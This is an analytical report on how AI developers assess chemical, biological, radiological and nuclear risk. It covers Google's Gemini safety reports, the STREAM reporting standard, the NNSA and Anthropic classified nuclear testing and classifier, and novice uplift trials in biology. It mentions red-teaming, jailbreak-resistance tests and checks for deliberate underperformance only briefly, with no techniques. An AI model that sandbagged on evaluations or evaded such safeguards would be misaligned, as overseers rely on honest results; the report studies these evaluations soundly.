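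The other evidence was fairly reassuring. Experts found that in all four CBRN domains, the model gave attackers with few or moderate resources minimal uplift over the web. Its answers were mostly accurate but added little to public information and left out details an attacker would need. Outside testers in chemistry and biology thought it might save trained people time, while less trained people got little from it and were sometimes worse off. Other outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices that included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

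Gemini 3 Pro may well have been safe to release. But although it was better at biology than a model released three months earlier, it did not trigger a warning that the earlier model had triggered. Google attributes this to a threshold "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Recalibrating a threshold after a false alarm is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether the new one is better or just looser. Google could have settled the question by also reporting how Gemini 3 Pro did against the old threshold.

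The change had less effect on the release than it might have, because Google kept CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution. Its rule is also to apply safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level.

### Gemini 4's staged release

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, but at first withheld it from the public. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the decision the same day. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented the model as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defense. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that the model was open to everyone, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced Google's approach to its safety and security. Google was evidently willing to stage a major release for safety reasons, but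 this doesn't establish that those reasons included a CBRN finding.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, has about a dozen pages on CBRN weapons. Google assessed the model against the critical and tracked levels, and looked at whether the model recognized tests and deliberately underperformed. Google also tested how well the safeguards covered CBRN topics and how well the chemistry and biology safeguards resisted jailbreaks. It had released far less to the public in the spring of 2025.

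### The missing report of spring 2025

When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, it called the model its most capable yet but published no safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described three sets of voluntary promises that this appeared to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models, including tests for dangerous abilities. It accepted a G7 code of conduct on transparency that October and made similar pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

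Google answered that it had tested the model before release, partly through evaluators outside the development team, and that a report was "forthcoming". It didn't tell Nolan and Kahn whether the British or American government institute had examined the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that companies unable to keep even their own voluntary promises were releasing models too quickly. OpenAI had also launched its Deep Research product weeks before publishing the report on it.

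Google published a model card on April 16. Fortune reported that Bankston, an AI governance expert, found it meager and worrisome, and that Google planned a fuller report only "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might then publish no tests of specialized versions, which can behave very differently from the original model.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By May 9, Google had removed that sentence from the card's introduction. Both versions put off the detailed technical report until after the 2.5 series became "generally available". Under this arrangement, a company can release a model to the public as a preview and publish the full explanation later, even though the preview label makes no difference to an attacker.

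### Can outsiders rely on a gate they cannot check?

The report's delay does not prove that Google tested the model late. If Google finished its tests before launch, as it said, its pre-release check could have worked properly without anyone outside the company knowing. Because Google hosts Gemini, it could also still have acted if a reader of the report had found a serious mistake.

But during those three weeks, the only evidence that the model had passed was Google's word. A company that has to publish on launch day must at least have its results and reasoning in order by then, and it knows that critics will compare them with its promises. Without that deadline, it can more easily give in to commercial pressure to launch. A safety check whose results are published only after launch deserves about as much trust as the company that runs it, and by then publication can only expose a bad decision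 to release the model.

Publishing a safety report on time solves only part of the problem. Google openly stated in the Deep Think model card what it did not yet know, which is more useful than a confident summary. But it withheld its threat scenarios to prevent misuse, so readers could see that the model had triggered an alert without being able to judge whether the alert threshold was set at the right level.

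### STREAM: what a report should contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They came from organizations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has six parts:

| Part | What the developer should report |
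|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat the test is about, any results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, who or what graded the answers, and checks on the grading |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for bringing out the model's ability |
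| Model performance | Typical or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or the reason for having none and an alternative comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence, what would prove it wrong, predictions for future models, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and notable disagreements |

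Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

They found that published reports often omit basic facts about method. Some place a model "above human average" without saying which humans, or leave it unclear whether a low score reflects weak ability, weak elicitation or active safeguards. Others alter public benchmarks without properly explaining how. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) rated Anthropic's chemical and biological reporting on Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, and found no such reporting for DeepSeek's R1.

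The CBRN section of the Gemini 3 Pro report is uneven by STREAM's criteria. Google names its benchmarks, describes the question types and discloses that it ran the full tests on an earlier, similar version of the model. But the section omits a sample question, the score that would have triggered an alert, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. The missing alert score matters most because Google had just changed the threshold.

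STREAM has limits. A company can follow it fully and still be reporting a poor test. The standard is also mainly for benchmarks, while Google's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro relied heavily on expert judgment and red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance for trials with human participants. The independent statement they propose is probably the most useful part for a case like Gemini 2.5 Pro, because someone outside Google could have confirmed the results on launch day without publishing anything dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice gives the AI Office a related role, since companies that sign it must send the office a safety report on each covered model.

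## Nuclear and radiological testing with the US Department of Energy

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks in April 2024. NNSA specialists tested the models in a classified setting, so Anthropic was not the only one assessing them. Very little of what they found is public. The main published figures are the error rates of a classifier that the NNSA and Anthropic built in 2025 to flag worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. No law required Anthropic to take part, and the NNSA had no power to stop a release.

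### Why a company cannot run these tests alone

A company can test a model's knowledge of biology by paying virologists to write questions and check the answers. Testing its knowledge of nuclear weapons is harder because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about designing and making the weapons and producing fissile material, unless the government has declassified it. Only people with the right clearance may have access to the restricted information, so a company without cleared staff can't lawfully hold the answers to realistic questions about weapon design.

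Secrecy also makes the results hard to publish. If the NNSA announced that a model had answered a particular question correctly, it would confirm that the answer was right. Even the questions could reveal which details the government considers important.

Ordinary testers can still study parts of the subject. The smuggling scenario in Amazon's 2026 trial did not require participants to know how a bomb works. Classification is a good explanation for the limited public evidence on nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for radiological weapons, which the trial also covered.

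### The first classified tests

Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* revealed the testing in November 2024. The NNSA had first tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, then moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, a digest of a WIRED article, the tests ran on Amazon's Top Secret cloud servers, which the Energy Department already used.

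NNSA specialists red-teamed successive Claude models to see whether AI could create or worsen nuclear risks. Like other red-teaming, these tests had no comparison group, so they did not measure uplift.

In a 2023 executive order, Biden told the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear and other risks. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, he called on the department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. These instructions applied to agencies, while Anthropic made its models available by agreement.

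A bad result could still have affected a release through Anthropic's own policy, because the company relied on the NNSA's nuclear and radiological findings when it assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

### From a secret list to a filter

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish potentially worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic's staff used the list to build the classifier, which labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

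The NNSA and Anthropic could not share their data for a test because they had to protect government secrets and users' privacy, respectively. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 synthetic prompts.

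In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts in a test and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, and all the errors were worrying prompts that it missed. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the accuracy as 96%, which readers could take to mean that the tool wrongly flags 4% of users.

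The makeup of the test set can also be roughly estimated from the published percentages. If the classifier mislabelled 3.8% of all prompts, all of these errors were misses, and it missed 5.2% of the worrying prompts, then about 73% of the prompts were worrying. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 worrying prompts and 80 harmless ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. The detection rate may also be overstated, because the classifier and its test were both based on the NNSA's idea of a worrying conversation, and both could miss requests that the NNSA had not anticipated.

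### Why rare threats produce false alarms

In real use, nearly all conversations are harmless. If 10 in every million were worrying, a classifier with a 94.8% detection rate would catch 9 or 10 of them. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 100 false alarms, and about one flag in twelve would be genuine. Reviewers could cope with that. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.01%, Anthropic would need about 30,000 harmless test conversations without a false alarm.

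The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic started using it. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic used a second automated step to review several flagged conversations together, and it correctly identified them as harmless. This is a sensible approach, because a second check that removed 99% of the 10,000 false alarms in the example would leave only 100.

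Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent deliberately worrying prompts during routine tests, and it flagged them. This was encouraging, though a real attacker would probably be more careful. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic examples had been clear-cut and that real conversations were often ambiguous.

At the time of the announcement, the classifier was experimental and monitored only some of Claude's traffic, so its 94.8% detection rate did not apply to the whole service.

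### Do other developers have similar arrangements?

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar filters with the NNSA. The Forum's AI-Nuclear Workstream brings member companies together with specialists in nuclear security and disarmament. The Forum publishes this work only after experts have carefully reviewed it, partly because publication could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. Other companies may therefore have adopted Anthropic's approach without saying so, and it is unclear whether the NNSA has tested any other developer's models.

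The other companies' known approaches vary. OpenAI sets no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, Google includes them in its single CBRN threshold, and Amazon ran its own trial. These approaches don't require access to secrets, and they can't establish how much information about weapon design a model contains.

### A dispute over something else

In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential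 implications for NNSA*).

A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government appealed, and the case was still open in June. It is unclear whether the NNSA stopped testing Claude or, if it did, whether it has resumed.

The dispute put the best-placed testers' access to Claude in doubt, although it was not about whether the model could help someone build a bomb. This is a weakness of a voluntary arrangement in which the government is also a customer. A company can stop cooperating, and an administration can cut off a company for unrelated reasons, even if both think the tests are useful.

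On June 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, also built with Amazon, for information classified up to Secret Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons secrets. The agency intends to use it first for its work on the Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI in science. The system could also make it easier to test commercial models against classified information, if the NNSA chose to use it for that. The executive order of June 2026 calls for classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities but creates no equivalent for nuclear weapons.

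### How system cards treat the four domains

Anthropic's recent reports cover biology and chemistry at far greater length than nuclear and radiological weapons. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has about 16 pages on chemical and biological tests and no corresponding section on nuclear and radiological tests.

The card gives much more detail about the chemistry findings than about the NNSA's. Two experts rated Mythos 5.1's help with chemistry as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. The card prints both the ratings and the scale, so readers can see that the experts disagreed and treat the finding with caution. Nobody outside the government and Anthropic can assess the NNSA's findings in this way.

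Anthropic's overall risk assessment has a similar gap. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside commentary, lists the three threats in the company's August 2026 risk report as misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The automated research category could cover nuclear weapons indirectly, because Anthropic gives weapons development as an example of research that AI might automate. But the threshold for that category is a model that can do the work of a large, top-tier research team, or dramatically accelerate it, and a model could give a small group real help long before reaching that level.

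In December 2025, shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework that covers all four CBRN domains. The company said its voluntary policy would continue to set out best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. Two months later it rewrote the voluntary policy without a nuclear or radiological threshold, so the policy covered less in these two domains than the compliance framework did.

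### Is the classifier guarding against a real danger?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the project is "security theater". *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, the institute's notice about the WIRED article, summarizes the argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

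The argument is strong against the idea that Claude contains a stolen bomb design, but weaker against the idea that a model could combine public physics and engineering into something useful, or help users interpret documents they already have. The NNSA's specialists are the right people to investigate this because they can compare the model's answers with the classified facts. But their findings are secret, so Khlaaf's doubt remains reasonable. Anthropic has shown that it can recognize many worrying questions, but it has published no evidence that unfiltered answers to them would have been dangerous.

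The NNSA could help by publishing a limited, independent statement of the kind the STREAM standard recommends, saying which model it tested, when, with how much effort, and whether the model gave significant help beyond public sources. This might still reveal something to a foreign weapons program, but much less than releasing the questions and scores would. Because the NNSA has no commercial stake in the release, its verdict would be more credible than a company's.

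The other main objection is that a lack of fissile material, not a lack of knowledge, stops people from building nuclear weapons. The basic science is 80 years old, as Briefly notes, and North Korea built a bomb without help from a chatbot. Advice cannot replace fissile material, which states make in large, expensive facilities and guard.

The difficulty of getting nuclear material limits how much danger a model can add. Suppose a group has a one in 10,000 chance of getting enough material, and a model raises its chance of then making a working weapon from 10% to 20%. The overall probability rises from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000. An uplift trial that gave everyone imaginary material would show the rise from 10% to 20%, but the overall probability would rise by only one in 100,000. A nuclear explosion could kill so many people that even this increase might justify a cheap filter, but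 it would hardly justify as much testing as biology gets.

The material barrier would matter less if a model could help people get past it. Amazon's smuggling scenario tested this, and its plans showed no significant uplift. A government that already has fissile material might benefit more from technical advice, but it also has its own scientists and can run an open-weight model that Anthropic's classifier doesn't monitor. The classifier is therefore most relevant to a fairly narrow group of people who have some prospect of obtaining material but lack a state's expertise.

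Radiological weapons don't need fissile material, so none of this applies to them. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, which governments license and track but which are far more widespread than weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. A better reason to give radiological weapons less attention is that they would probably kill far fewer people than an epidemic or a nuclear explosion. Still, the radiological plans were the only ones in Amazon's trial to show material uplift, and testers can study much of this risk without classified information. Developers therefore have less excuse for omitting radiological tests from their system cards than for omitting nuclear ones.

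## Two trials with novices: what assistance changed

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI models help people with little training in biology. In a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, novices with AI models were no more likely to complete a sequence of practical tasks than novices with only the internet. In a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, novices worked on hard biology problems at a computer, and those with models did several times better than those without. Both studies relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025. The models were already on the market, so neither result could affect the decision to release them, and no law required either study.

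### The benchmark that raised concern

In April 2025, SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in virology experiments. In the version used for comparisons with people, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies exactly which statements are true. Someone guessing at random would have a one in 16 chance of getting a question with 4 statements right, and a one in 1,024 chance with 10.

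Expert virologists score about 22% on average. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of them, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialties. Model scores have since risen much further, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in November 2026. SecureBio found that Astra's biology results were mixed compared with those of earlier models and showed no distinct step up.

The o3 result alarmed people because troubleshooting takes practical judgment that untrained people lack. But a high score shows only that a model can answer questions that experts wrote in technical language. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful reply, recognize a bad reply and then do the work by hand.

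### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do all that. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so some already knew the subject.

Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI models.

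Participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Their five tasks together modeled viral reverse genetics, a way of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials and did not form a real production process. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. The scientists who checked the results did not know which group each sample came from.

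The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Hong and colleagues also registered their main measure of success, completing all three core tasks, before the trial began, which made it harder to pick a convenient measure afterward.

The table combines their main result with the rates for individual tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

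| Measure | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture, a core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| Follow-up task | 10% | 7% |

### What nine successes can show

People with models were 21% less likely to complete the core sequence than people without them (5.2% against 6.6%, a risk ratio of 0.79). But only nine people completed it, so one more success in the group with models would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two more to 1.18.

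Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely such a result was by chance. If the models made no difference and the nine successes fell at random among the 153 participants, at least four would land in the group with models 76% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 5%, so the trial provided no evidence that the models helped people finish.

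The models may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that cut the success rate by about three-quarters and with models that more than double it.

Even a doubled success rate in the trial itself would not have been statistically significant. If 10 of the 77 people with models had finished, against the same 5 of 76 without, the ratio would have been almost 2. But if those 15 successes fell at random, at least 10 would land in the group with models about 14% of the time. For the corresponding probability to be below 5%, the group would have needed 13 successes, more than two and a half times the other group's rate.

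A true doubling is also still possible, partly because the trial did not precisely measure the success rate without models. Suppose that rate is really 4% and models raise it to 8%. The internet group would then have about a one in five chance of doing at least as well as it did, and the group with models would have about a one in four chance of doing no better than it did. The chance of both is about one in 20, which is low but not low enough to rule out a doubling.

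The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At those rates, 75 people per group would have been enough. They calculated that, at the rate they actually saw without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (successes per failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, the standard used in planning, a trial would need about 350 people per group.

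The trial is much better evidence against the large effect that many experts expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 people conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute before the trial's results were known. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 participants would have been about one in a million.

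Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. Most experts therefore overestimated what novices could do even without AI.

The trial's results make it very unlikely that mid-2025 models enabled a large share of novices to complete this sequence in eight weeks, but they cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none. The trial did not cover experts, teams or people who practice for a year. It also did not cover the work of getting materials and setting up a laboratory, because Active Site supplied both.

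Five people in the group without AI (6.6%) completed all three core tasks in at most 156 hours, with almost no laboratory experience and no teacher. The tasks were simplified and separate, so completing them didn't show that any of the five could make a virus from start to finish. But uplift measures only what a model adds, so finding none doesn't establish whether novices' ability without a model is already a concern.

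### Signs of a smaller benefit

Cell culture showed the clearest difference. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. If models made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 5.9% by Fisher's test, just above the usual 5% cutoff. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the probability was 2.5%.

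This is decent evidence that the models helped with cell culture, but a little weaker than 2.5% sounds. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If the models had no effect on any task and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 5% would be almost 19%. The researchers also tested only for a benefit, not for harm.

Under the main measure, someone who completed two core tasks counts as a failure, just like someone who never started. To measure partial progress, the researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps.

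That is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a later step must have passed the earlier ones, so a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. In a statistical analysis of how far people got, the probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, but did not clearly help them finish.

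After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that AI has similar but not identical effects on different tasks, and it allows for some people being more able than others. Several weak signals can then add up to a stronger one. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate is that AI access multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is in that range, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence.)

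A modest benefit is the best single guess from this trial, but it is uncertain. The researchers chose the combined analysis after the main results were in, and it generalizes to a "typical" task from only five tasks.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without came to think models would have helped them more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. Practiced users might have benefited more from the same models.

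### Similar models, but at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology tasks done on a computer ("in silico") rather than in a laboratory. Participants worked on eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity and used many of the same models as Active Site's participants, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

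The study had two separate groups of participants. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding tasks. Each typically did one task, either with models or without. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

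Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without and 22.2% for experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, and did worse only on a molecular biology test, where they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%.

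The comparison with experts is not entirely fair, because the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30. The extra time did little for novices without models, who scored 5.1% on the virology test, not far above what guessing might achieve. But experts might have scored higher with 90 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times the original rate. This is a large effect, but the study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, overstates it. The 95% interval for that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which is not the same as a ratio of success rates. Someone who is right 5% of the time gets about one answer right for every 19 wrong, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

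The other limitation is that only ten participants answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, so the study is better evidence of how models perform across many questions than of how much different people benefit from them.

The models' safeguards don't appear to have been much of an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of difficulty with them among 89.6% of participants who had models. Some of those participants may never have met a refusal, so the figure doesn't show that 89.6% found the safeguards easy to overcome. The finding also predates much of the filtering that companies now apply to biology.

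### Why the results differ

The tasks explain the gap better than the quality of the AI, which can't account for much because the two studies used many of the same models at about the same time. At a computer, a novice can copy the model's reply as the answer. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice the score of novices with models. In a laboratory, a person still has to carry out the model's advice, even when it is perfect.

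The scoring also allows larger ratios on computer-based tests than on lab tasks. If unassisted people get 5% of questions right, a perfect score would be a 20-fold improvement. In the cell culture task, 55.3% of people succeeded without models, so even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. Odds ratios avoid this ceiling, but the odds ratio for cell culture was about 1.8, well below 4.16.

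The unassisted participants in the laboratory also had more chances to catch up, with eight weeks, unlimited attempts and videos of people doing similar work. A model that saves someone three days of reading may determine whether they can answer a question within 90 minutes, but make no difference to whether they succeed within eight weeks.

Zhang and colleagues found one exception, a long virology task for which they gave both groups the main published paper on the subject. People with models scored 53.4% and people without scored 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models may therefore usually help in part by providing the right source, which is much less useful to someone who already has it. This evidence is weak because the task had other problems, including an instruction that the researchers accidentally left out.

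The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two studies that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That fits Anthropic's planning trial, in which Claude Opus 4 raised scores for written plans about 2.5-fold, and the British finding of a nearly fivefold effect on written virology protocols. Developers should therefore not treat a large uplift in writing as an estimate of the uplift in practice.

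The digital result still matters for safety because an attacker would need to do some of the work at a computer, and someone who can do that part alone needs fewer skilled accomplices. The review also cites an OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit over using the internet alone on written biological threat tasks. The measured benefit for written biology tasks went from slight to large within about two years, although the studies set different tasks. The benefit for laboratory work could grow in the same way.

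### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Skeptics of AI-assisted bioweapons often point to tacit knowledge, the skills people gain through practice and find hard to write down. People don't learn to ride a bicycle from a description, for example. If the main obstacle to making a pathogen is this kind of skill, better answers from a model will not help a novice much, and benchmark scores can keep rising without a matching rise in danger.

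*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, based on the view that a lack of skill often holds untrained people back more than a lack of knowledge. The Active Site trial seems to support this view. Participants had models that could outscore virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting, but hardly any participants completed the core sequence.

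The details of the trial fit the argument less well. More than half of the novices succeeded at cell culture without AI, far more than the researchers had expected, and models seem to have helped more with this task than with the others. By that argument, novices should have struggled most with cell culture and models should have helped least, because it depends heavily on sterile handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Success was much rarer in the second core task, which includes a step that people can work out entirely on a computer, and the group with models did slightly worse at it.

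Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to find out why. In the original count, 60 people with models got far enough in this task to request materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. Most people therefore appeared to have the right plan but lack the practical skill to carry it out.

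But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. The models had often given bad advice on the computer-based step.

This reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial showed manual skill to be a barrier, but doesn't refute it, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The 41% success rate in that group may also overstate how much a workable plan helped, because people careful enough to choose correctly may have been better in the laboratory too. Wrong advice explains why people with models failed, but not why people without models did about as well. Presumably those without models made plenty of mistakes of their own.

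In the SecureBio essay *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They point to the thousands of students, some still in high school, who learn basic laboratory skills for an international competition each year.

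The distinction is useful, and the cell culture result supports it. Their claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills is weaker. Active Site's participants had the equipment, the materials and eight weeks, yet 94% did not complete three simplified tasks. Unlike the participants, students in a competition generally have teachers. It may be easy to learn each skill but hard to get them all to work in the same few weeks.

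Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than Jia and colleagues. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial doesn't refute this, because a determined attacker may work longer and harder than a paid volunteer. But without a comparison group, examples of good advice cannot show how many people would succeed because of it.

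Lack of hands-on skill slows novices down whatever advice a model gives them, but it looks like a poor reason to stop worrying. Some of what looked like lack of skill in 2025 was bad advice, and developers are working to improve their models' advice. People who already have the skill don't face this obstacle. OpenAI's outside experts thought ChatGPT agent would help people with laboratory experience most, which a trial with novices cannot test.

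### The results are already old

By December 2026, the main models in the laboratory trial were about 16 to 20 months old. The two newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants only in August 2025, when the trial was more than half over. The computer-based study used models of about the same age, and only 11% of its participants used Opus 4, which was released halfway through the study.

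Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. Both improvements should help novices in particular. The researchers reasonably expect that future trials could find greater uplift, but correcting a model's advice in old conversations does not show how many people would have succeeded with the corrected advice.

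Two newer benchmarks come closer to laboratory work, but neither involves a novice at a bench. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three tasks that combine biology and software, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. The agents were weaker where a task called for new reasoning rather than published knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. Everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built on polished figures from scientific papers may leave out.

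The evidence on whether AI models give novices material uplift is far from conclusive. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Some used Beam, which was about to be released, and others used Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Beam group's plans scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and one outlier strongly affected the result. The developers concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

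The trial can't support that conclusion. Comparing two models shows which one helps more, but not how much either helps beyond internet access alone, and a very small sample can miss a large effect. The comparison can help answer a narrower question, whether releasing Beam would increase the risk now that Kimi K3 is already available. Nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory.

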